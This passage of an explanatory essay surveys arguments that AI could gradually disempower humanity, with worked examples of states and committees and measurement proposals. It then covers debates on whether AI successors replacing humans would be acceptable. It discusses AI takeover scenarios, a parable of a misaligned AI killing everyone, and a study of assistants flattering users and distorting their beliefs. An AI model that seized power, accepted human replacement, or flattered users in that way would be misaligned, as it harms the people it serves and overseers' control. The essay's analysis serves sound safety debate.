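2. They do so partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because they rely on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people find it harder to correct them.
4. Where an institution already gains from harming people, AI helps it to do so more effectively.
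5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics make one another worse.
6. Together they could leave humanity permanently unable to command resources or affect events, and perhaps unable to feed itself.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the main point more simply to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western states educated their citizens and gave them political power largely because this produced better armies and richer economies. His account leaves out the people who campaigned for their rights, but many of those campaigns relied on strikes and mass refusal, which work only against someone who needs the people taking part.

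*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future economy run by AI to rentier states, which are funded mainly by a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for generous public services. But ordinary Saudis and Omanis have little say over their governments, so they illustrate disempowerment better than poor people would. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has great oil wealth and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily.

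### How the losses spread

In the economy, people would first lose wages and then their role in decisions. Economists point out that trading with someone who is worse at everything can still be profitable, so some human jobs might remain. Duvenaud replies that dealing with people also has costs, and that companies would come to consider it irresponsible to involve slow, unreliable humans in automated production. Investors would get better returns from machines than from universities, so fewer people would acquire the skills to compete.

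Until now, a culture could last only if it kept its followers alive and working. A movement that persuaded farmers to stop farming would soon run out of food, but it could last and spread if AI did the farming. Tom Davidson, a critic of the paper, accepts this as a new danger in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). AI would also produce much of what people read and watch. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It adds that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this is from 2014, which is too early to establish much about their effects.

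Political leaders would rely more and more on AI advisers. Duvenaud expects this to work well at first, since good politicians already depend on advisers and AI might represent voters' interests better. Later, politicians could do little more than pass along the AI's advice. Voters might elect one party after another that promised to keep people in charge, and each might break that promise for fear of falling behind other countries.

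These changes could reinforce one another. A country might protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money lobbying against the law and persuading the public to accept its repeal. If it were repealed, they would earn more and could spend more. Davidson asks why the feedback shouldn't work the other way, since people start with money, votes and a culture that values them, and each could protect the others.

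Feedback can also be too weak to destroy people's influence. Suppose that every percentage point of influence people lose causes a further loss of g points in the next round. If g is less than 1, an initial loss of 10 points grows to a total of

10 / (1 − g)

points. If g is 0.5, people lose 20 points in all and keep most of their influence. If g is 0.9, they lose 100 points and have none left. Nobody has measured anything like g, so the fact that the three kinds of loss are connected doesn't establish that they would run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption, such as a war that destroyed chip factories, would give people time to react.

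### A state that stops needing its people

Imagine a country with 200,000 soldiers and 10 million workers. Each worker pays $10,000 a year in tax, giving the government $100 billion. A tenth of the workers go on strike for better pensions, which would cost $5 billion a year. The strike costs the government $10 billion a year in lost tax, so it is cheaper to pay the pensions. The government could order the army to break the strike, but many soldiers have parents or friends among the strikers, and some would refuse.

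Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects $190 billion a year from AI companies and $10 billion from people. Autonomous weapons and a few hundred officers have replaced the army. If people who pay a tenth of the personal tax strike, the government loses only $1 billion a year. The pensions would still cost $5 billion, so refusing is now cheaper. If the strikers block roads, the government needs only a few hundred officers to cooperate to clear them.

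The government may pay the pensions anyway. It is twice as rich as before, and its leaders may be decent people and may want to win the next election. But people now depend on those leaders' goodwill and respect for the law, whereas before they could also hurt a government that refused to pay. They would have much less power to stop a later government from cancelling an election, even though the constitution hasn't changed and every AI system has done what its owner wanted.

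The AI companies now have the leverage, because the government depends on their taxes. A company that pays $60 billion of the tax can threaten to move abroad, which would cut the government's revenue by 30%.

Duvenaud expects people without jobs to protest more, since they would have the time and perhaps AI to help them organize. Wiblin saw a tension between people losing power and becoming better able to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed and said this is why governments would restrict their freedom. Governments would also have less to lose by doing so, since they would no longer need people to move about freely and get to work.

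### Building AI is not the same as being needed

A few companies build the most capable AI, and their staff have the most influence over a system while they are designing and training it. Billions of people have leverage every day because they work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and they don't need to understand AI or agree about it to have that leverage. Developers' success in building what they intended can't make up for the loss of this leverage. Farm labourers, for example, lost bargaining power because the combine harvester worked as its engineers intended.

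Better alignment could speed up humans' loss of power, because companies and ministries are quicker to replace people with AI they can trust. An AI that often misbehaved would leave more work for humans, but unreliable AI brings dangers of its own. The builder's advantage can therefore lower the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of gradual disempowerment.

The builders' leverage may be temporary too. AI is taking over much of their work, and engineers the company no longer needs can't influence how it uses its models by threatening to resign. The people with legal control of the company could keep their power for longer.

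### Would anyone stay in charge?

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI or end with a few humans in control. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if their AI served them faithfully. He says everyone could lose power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

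*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how AI owners could cause this concentration by turning their economic power into political power. Nobody would have to stage a coup. In the imaginary state, the AI companies gained their leverage by paying most of the tax. Davidson considers this a distinct route to extreme concentration of power, because the people at the top only have to let markets and competition operate. For nearly everyone else, the result could be much the same as losing power to AI.

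Kulveit and colleagues answer, in part, that the people nominally in charge of a large organization often serve it more than they direct it. The British tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. If a government's AI served the institution, officials might end up approving whatever the AI proposed. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both citizens and other parts of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Another reader objected that British kings lost their power more through violent takeover than gradually, since Parliament fought and executed Charles I and later overthrew James II.

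Another argument is that competition could remove humans from power. In one thought experiment, two groups of humans each have an AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and group B tells its AI to do the same while keeping B's humans in charge. One of the paper's authors predicted that A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed. He argued that if alignment works, B's AI can compete in the same way as A's and let B's humans decide how to use what it gains. B would then need to use only a tiny fraction of its resources to keep its people alive, he said.

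Greenblatt also considered what would happen if alignment still needed work. Suppose B's starting position is anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with equal probability. B spends a month on alignment, which succeeds half the time. B now leads only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning with aligned AI is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

instead of the one half it would have had if alignment cost nothing. B pays heavily, but it pays only once, and Greenblatt would call its defeat a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment.

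In a long enough competition, a group falls further behind if keeping humans in charge slows its growth every year than if it uses up some resources once. A group that gives up 10% of its resources once still has 90% of what it would otherwise have had, however long the competition lasts. If it instead grows by 1% less each year, it has only about half of what it would otherwise have had after 70 years. Having people check the AI's work slows growth every year, because the checking never ends. Growth hardly slows if people only decide how to use the profits, but then they have to trust that the AI's reports of what it is doing are accurate.

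### Influence without work

People could lose their jobs and still own property. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to the humans who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments can tax anything above that. People could have AI invest their money. But he concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so ownership by itself would protect very few.

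Duvenaud and his colleagues reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses all their savings can keep earning, but a pensioner can't, and under full automation everyone would be like the pensioner. Owning assets in the old economy also doesn't guarantee a share of the new one. Duvenaud says the English aristocracy owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. In 2025, the paper's defenders noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic.

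Duvenaud thinks life could be very comfortable for a long time before land or energy became scarce. Once they were scarce, a family living on an acre might look "criminally decadent" to a society that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds. Greenblatt argues that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of the world's output today, and would cost a smaller share of a much larger economy. This suggests that somebody could afford to feed people, but it offers less reassurance that people could keep their land when others were willing to pay far more for it. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument against humans collecting a small income forever.

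A universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would cover people who own nothing. But Duvenaud worries that if the total payout were fixed, one group could gain only if another lost, and people would have reason to fear one another's free speech and education. He acknowledges that people could also campaign together for a larger total.

Law could give people back some of their old leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and making democracy faster and more representative. In the imaginary state, the tax from AI companies could go directly to citizens, who would vote each year on how much to pass on to the government. Ministers would again need people's consent for their budget, even if nobody worked. Somebody would still have to stop ministers from seizing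 the money, so such a system would be much easier to set up while the state still needed workers and soldiers. The token tax paper gives the same reason for legislating early. Kulveit and colleagues still write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The economist Tyler Cowen questioned whether humans were ever in control. He argued that a single person has almost no power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite to exploit one person, and he saw no good reason to expect AI systems to unite against humans. The paper, which doesn't claim that they would, argues that even people without political power have had some protection because others needed their work, and that they could lose this protection without anyone conspiring against them.

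### Assistants that warn people

Truthful AI assistants might make the process easier to stop. Davidson expects the leaders of a few countries and companies to ask their AI what competition is doing to them and to learn that they are about to lose control. They could then use AI to help them negotiate. Ordinary people could have AI that represented their political interests. Since the loss would be gradual, people would understand it better as it happened, and millions of AI researchers could work on remaining flaws in alignment. Davidson therefore sees a case for leaving much of the work until later.

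His argument is more convincing for leaders than for everyone else. A perfectly honest assistant could tell the strikers in the imaginary state that their strike no longer mattered, but it couldn't make the government need them. If people wait for clear evidence, they may therefore have little power left to act on it. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI good enough to organize effective protests or a coup, and he expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves.

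Even leaders with good advice might fail to cooperate. One of the paper's authors imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. Other readers pointed out that leaders already ignore good advice and choose bad advisers.

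The assistants would also have to tell people things they didn't want to hear. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. In the paper's examples, an assistant confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy, or writes all of a user's romantic messages and specifies how many hours to wait before replying. A developer who optimizes for immediate approval could therefore end up with an assistant that flatters people when they need a warning. Developers can address this, for instance by asking users weeks later whether they regret following the advice.

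AI's influence on culture might be easier to resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whoever produces most of a culture also shapes what consumers want, so human buyers can't be relied on to limit that influence. They note that poorly paid people running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan already influence American political debate. One reader replied that Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because few royalists were as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, groups that defend human interests could make equally engaging material with 1% of the resources, and people might prefer it.

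### Measuring the loss

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, report that there are no widely accepted measures of how much decision-making power people are losing. They propose looking at decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it could not settle the decision without every one of its members. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

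In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members can pass a decision, and there are 10 such groups of three. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the 10 groups is entirely human. The three remaining people can still win every vote, but only if they all agree. If AI replaces a third member, humans can't decide anything by themselves.

AI can also reduce human influence without being a member of the group that makes a decision. If it chooses which two proposals reach an all-human committee, the members may only be choosing between two versions of the same policy. Moon and Boudreaux include this kind of agenda control in their model. In the model's extreme case, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure, and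 checking whether organizations could still return decisions to people. Their model gives researchers something to measure, but not an estimate of how far the process has gone.

The largest study of actual use, *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, concerns the disempowerment of individuals. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Signs that users had adopted a distorted view or acted on one appeared in 0.048% of all conversations.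 This is probably an underestimate, since people may not realize they have been misled or may never return to say so.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. They distinguish what they measured from Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which is more permanent and concerns whole institutions. The two could be connected, because people will probably compete with people who use AI before they compete with independent AI. If teams of people and AI win while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, the economy could drift away from human values while people still have jobs.

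Figures on how widely people use AI are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, and Duvenaud has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who has AI write all their code may have gained power by doing so. It suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, testing whether they can predict what a system will do, and slipping bad decisions into the ones they review to see whether they object. If a bank tested its loan officers this way and they approved 18 out of 20 loans that they obviously should have rejected, it would know that their approval was a weak safeguard. One reader noted that such tests would miss officers who spot the bad loans but say nothing because they fear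 the consequences.

The imaginary state suggests three better measures of people's leverage over their government than how many of them use AI: the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on work, the number of people it needs to enforce an unpopular order, and the damage a general strike would do to it. If all three fell for several years while living standards rose, people would be losing leverage while they had little reason to complain.

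## Would replacement by AI be less bad because humans made it?

Some people would mind losing the future to AI less than losing it to aliens, because they regard AI as humanity's offspring. If they are right, disempowerment could be less of a loss but just as likely. This is separate from the builder's advantage, which makes disempowerment less likely if developers can shape an AI's aims.

Both claims make building AI look better, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose someone rates displacement by aliens as a loss of 100 points and expects a 10% chance of displacement by AI. If they consider displacement by AI equally bad, the expected loss is 10 points. If they decide that AI successors would be humanity's descendants and lower the loss to 25, the expected loss falls to 2.5, although no AI system has become safer. They could now accept a 40% chance of displacement for the same expected loss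 as before. A developer who reasoned like this might take fewer precautions and so make displacement more likely.

### From "mind children" to descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known name in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had replaced humans. He compared the machines of his time to newborns that need constant attention, and expected them to become as complex as people within a century. Elon University quotes his argument that people evolved to live in villages of up to 200 relatives and friends but now live among millions of strangers. He proposed that people change themselves and build "robot children" better suited to the new conditions.

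The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, developed this into an argument in two essays for Quillette. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributed much of the fear of AI to "othering", or treating a group with suspicion because it seems different, and to fear of change. Four months later, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he wrote that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and not competing aliens. This is a direct challenge to the second species argument, which treats AI as a rival. Hanson's case goes roughly as follows:

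1. AIs will inherit much of human culture, which makes them humanity's descendants.
2. Even without AI, future humans would have very different values from people today and would displace them.
3. Replacement by AI is therefore much like the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next.
4. People generally accept that later generations will take over and live by their own values, so they should accept this from AI too.

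Hanson expects AI to arrive through gradual, mostly lawful competition between many companies. He doesn't defend killing anyone, and he thinks people could reasonably fear a violent seizure of human property.

Others go further. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he would be fine with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The article shows that some people close to AI development hold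 this view, but not how common it is, since the guests were invited.

Sutton's comparison of AIs to children is a good reason not to treat AIs cruelly if they can suffer, but a weaker reason to give them power. Parents can't switch their children off, but they don't let a toddler run the household, and the police can stop a grown child who attacks someone.

### Do AIs inherit what matters?

Hanson defines "genes" as anything in people that shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build.

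*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, objects that Hanson mixes up different lines of inheritance. People carry DNA, gut bacteria and ideas, and each has its own descendants. An AI would inherit human ideas but no DNA, so AIs that replaced people could carry on their songs but not their genetic line. Hanson calls it an evolutionary mistake to fight one's descendants, but on this view people who object to being replaced are defending one lineage against another. The post adds that natural selection doesn't favour indulging every descendant, since even the bacteria that people excrete would count as descendants under Hanson's definition.

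In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson replies that he means "descendants" literally. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes, whether or not they contain DNA. He accepts that a kicked pebble has "descendants" if it knocks other pebbles the same way, but says they are worth little because they share few features with it and soon stop. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants, and are most likely to spread. He expects advanced AIs to do well on these criteria.

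Hanson's criterion about harm counts against AIs in the case that worries people most, where they kill or dispossess humanity, because they would be harming humanity's other descendants, including everybody's children. So even by his standard, whether AIs deserve indulgence depends on how they would treat people.

Even if Hanson is right about the word, that may not give anyone a reason to care. Several of his readers objected that people love particular human beings and value traits such as human-like experience, and don't care about descendants as such. Another pointed out that the distant ancestors of mammals are extinct, and asked why one of them, had it been able to think about it, should have cared whether mice would exist 200 million years later. Natural selection explains many human wishes, but people who use contraception are not making a mistake merely because they leave fewer descendants.

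It seems to matter more what AIs inherit from humans than whether they inherit anything at all. One reader imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer, who would find most of it incomprehensible but would still recognize families, love and beauty. The same visitor would find nothing to care about in a world where machines endlessly cleaned spotless, empty houses. Those machines could still be descendants in Hanson's sense, because people had built them and taught them to value cleanliness.

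Hanson's first premise is therefore comforting only to the extent that developers pass on what people value, and it is uncertain how far training does this. An AI might disobey its developers and still care about love and art, so a failure of alignment wouldn't always produce a worthless successor. But failing to make an AI obey and failing to give it human values probably go together. If so, the idea that AIs are humanity's children is least comforting in the scenarios where AI is most likely to take over.

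### Is it like any other change of generations?

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that humanity's future was never going to be "aligned". Human cultures can vary enormously, and they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, 30 years would bring as much change as 1,500 years do now, so people could live to see a world run by humans whose values they found repellent.

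Hanson says that a sudden AI takeover would differ from this because the new minds would come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, change would be even faster, and a single dominant AI would be less likely to respect the property of "obsolete" humans. He doubts that the material matters and thinks such a takeover is implausible. One reader replied that he had failed to highlight that everyone might die. In an ordinary change of generations, old people die of old age, usually after helping to raise their successors, and the young mostly let them keep their savings.

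Hanson writes that working adults could in theory kill all the retirees and take their property, but that laws, social disapproval and the fear of being the next victims deter them. He expects similar pressures to restrain AIs. He also denies that AIs would automatically unite against humans, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. Carlsmith doubts that these protections would be enough if AIs had most of the military and police power. He also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that developers train AIs to fit human jobs to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours.

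In his main reply, Carlsmith accepts Hanson's pessimism about future humans for the sake of argument. If human values would drift until the future contained nothing we would care about, even on reflection, he argues that we would have reason to worry about future humans too, without worrying any less about AI, and to try harder to influence both.

Hanson answers that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values in place. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If humans accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had prevented their creation. He would instead ask whether the Greeks would approve of modern values if they thought them through. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, could have come to see that it was wrong and been glad that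 later generations abolished it. But Hanson doesn't believe that reasoning had much to do with how values changed, so he can't easily argue that the Greeks would approve on reflection.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling other people's values. He thinks people should leave room for moral progress, and he worries that humanity will treat digital minds badly. But he denies that all fear of those who are different is prejudice, since it is reasonable to keep children away from a neighbour who likes to murder people.

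It is unclear how much more we would have in common with human descendants than with AIs. Some of Hanson's readers argued that human brains and emotions limit what human cultures can come to value, and that AIs have no such limits. Hanson replied that the human range is "plenty terrifying enough". That range does include slave traders and mass murderers, but comparing the risks requires knowing where in the range of possible values each kind of successor would probably fall. The long record of human children is evidence about human successors, but there is no such record for AIs capable of replacing them.

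### What living people could lose

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of "Going Extinct" from the state of "Being Extinct" that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or killed people against their will. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, so there would be nothing wrong with humanity dying out if everyone freely chose not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad, for example because nobody would finish its science or enjoy the lives that might have followed. For this reason, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

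AI successors could make up for some of what would be lost beyond the deaths themselves, by continuing scientific work and living worthwhile lives. But nothing they did later would compensate the people AI had killed, who would lose as much whether humans or aliens had built it.

Derek Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement," published in *Bioethics* in 2017, argues that if people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. Most people already accept that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by making future lives much worse, even though different people might exist as a result. Shiller sees no good reason to accept one principle and reject the other. He concludes that if artificial beings could live much better lives than humans with the same land, energy and materials,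 the decent thing would be to let humanity gradually die out and leave those resources to them.

Shiller explicitly rules out forcing replacement on anyone, so the argument can't excuse a takeover. It also assumes that people can give artificial minds whatever morally relevant traits they choose, and can fairly easily leave out human vices such as cruelty. Developers can't yet do this reliably, so the most careful argument for replacement depends on much more control over AI than they now have.

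People can also lose their say over the future without dying. Hanson admits that humans might live comfortably but no longer be "at the center of running our civilization". He suggests that people insure themselves against AI taking most jobs, with policies that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as computer hardware, energy and land. This could protect their incomes, but it wouldn't restore their say over the future.

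The interests of living people can also be a reason to build AI sooner. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk of extinction. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would lead to about 680 million preventable deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives on average. On these figures the pause would be worse for people alive now, but they assume that AI medicine would work immediately and for every cause of death. If AI would have saved only a tenth of those people, the pause would lead to 68 million preventable deaths, slightly fewer than the number of lives it would save.

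Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the human species as such. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the second, everyone alive gets two hellish years and is then replaced by new humans. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but that mainly shows that people want to avoid two years of hell. In a better test, everyone alive would get the same 100 good years in both cases, and people would choose only whether humans or aliens come next.

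### Could an AI civilisation be valuable?

Barnett's more important argument concerns the distant future. Many people who want to delay AI reason that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. Barnett replies that this is true of an asteroid that wipes out all complex life, but that AIs which replaced humanity might build a great civilisation. Someone who values all conscious beings equally can't assume such a future is worthless. He suspects that the usual argument for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. In an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he finds a clear case for long delay from only one of several moral perspectives, and he rejects that perspective.

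Human disempowerment and the loss of all future value are therefore different harms, and each can happen without the other.

| Outcome | What living people lose | What the future loses, if all conscious beings count equally |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills all complex life | Their lives | Nearly everything |
| AI kills everyone and fills space with unconscious machines | Their lives | Nearly everything |
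| AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilisation | Their lives | Perhaps little |
| AI takes control, keeps people comfortable and flourishes itself | Their say over the future | Perhaps little |
| AI keeps people comfortable but stops any other worthwhile life from spreading | Their say over the future | Most of it |
| People freely choose to die out and leave a flourishing AI civilisation | Little | Perhaps little |

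The entries for AI would be the same if aliens had built the AI. Its being made by humans would help only if that made the outcomes in the better rows more likely.

Barnett's argument doesn't defeat the case for delay unless AI civilisations would be about as valuable as human ones on average. Let a human-led future have a value of 1 and an AI-led future an average value of v. If a delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by d, it gains

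d × (1 − v)

Suppose that d is one percentage point and v is 0.8, so that AI successors would achieve most of what humans could. The delay then gains 0.2% of the value of the whole future. If that future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable, a ten-year delay loses 0.000001% of its value. The gain is 200,000 times as large as the loss. Delay stops being worthwhile only if v is extremely close to 1 or greater than 1, and if it is greater, the same reasoning would make a takeover desirable.

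Barnett thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than a human one. Critics on the forum replied that humans share many values with the next generation but not with an AI that takes over. In a reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one reader argued that other humans who reflect carefully on their preferences are more likely to reach values the reader would endorse. Barnett answered that the relevant AIs are the ones developers will actually build, using human data, rather than minds picked at random.

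Yudkowsky and Soares give the most pessimistic answer in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book. They think a superintelligence built in the current rush might not be conscious in the way that matters, and that even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They still want people to build superintelligence one day, and would find it dystopian to lock in twenty-first-century values forever. They say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like human ones.

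In a parable by Soares, an AI engineer is reassured by the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then kills everyone, along with the young civilisations on other planets, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance. People who want a future with many different kinds of minds can't give absolute power to one that would prevent the others from existing.

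The parable shows that complexity isn't enough for value, but not that AI will produce puppet shows. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most possible minds don't value variety or tolerance. But training on human culture could make tolerant minds much more likely than they would be by chance, so Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast depends on their wider pessimism about what training instils.

Even a poor successor could be better than nothing if humanity were going to die out anyway. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* discusses a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to prepare artificial successors in case humans go extinct. It warns that the plan might lead people to accept extinction too early, and questions the value of successors without conscious experience. The proposal compares AI successors with an empty planet, so it gives no reason to prefer them to living people.

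### Facts and values

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found that people who discuss whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor disagree about both forecasts and values. Some optimists expect AI to save humanity from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which anyone who cares about people would welcome. Others hope that AI will carry life from Earth into space even if all humans die, which someone could agree will happen and still consider a disaster.

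To separate the two kinds of disagreement, suppose everybody became certain that AI successors would be conscious and kind, would value variety and would leave people unharmed. Yudkowsky and Soares would lose most of their objections, so their dispute with Hanson is largely factual. Carlsmith's doubts about whether law would restrain powerful AIs are factual too. The On Memetics objection would remain, because AIs would still carry none of our DNA and people would have to decide how much that mattered to them.

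*Alignment and Succession*, a 2026 critique of the wish for AI to succeed humanity, would still object to part of the plan. It separates the view that AIs should be in control from the view that a universe in which only AIs had experiences could be better than a human one. It compares the second view to replacing a forest with plastic plants that have more of every quality people say they like. It argues that people can have their own goals and defend their place in the world without proving that they are the best possible use of its atoms. One reader replied that a better forest needn't be plastic and could have taller trees and no mosquitoes. Another felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, a disagreement with the critique that no experiment on a language model could settle.

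People who disagree about values would still need a fair way to decide whether AI should replace humanity. Chin and colleagues warn that an ideology could persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals, which they count as a loss of control. Shiller's version of replacement at least depends on people's consent. A few developers who built a successor because they preferred it would be deciding for everyone else, and people who later changed their minds might be unable to reverse the decision. If humans stay in charge, they can choose to create successors later. But if AIs can suffer, people might mistreat enormous numbers of them in the meantime.
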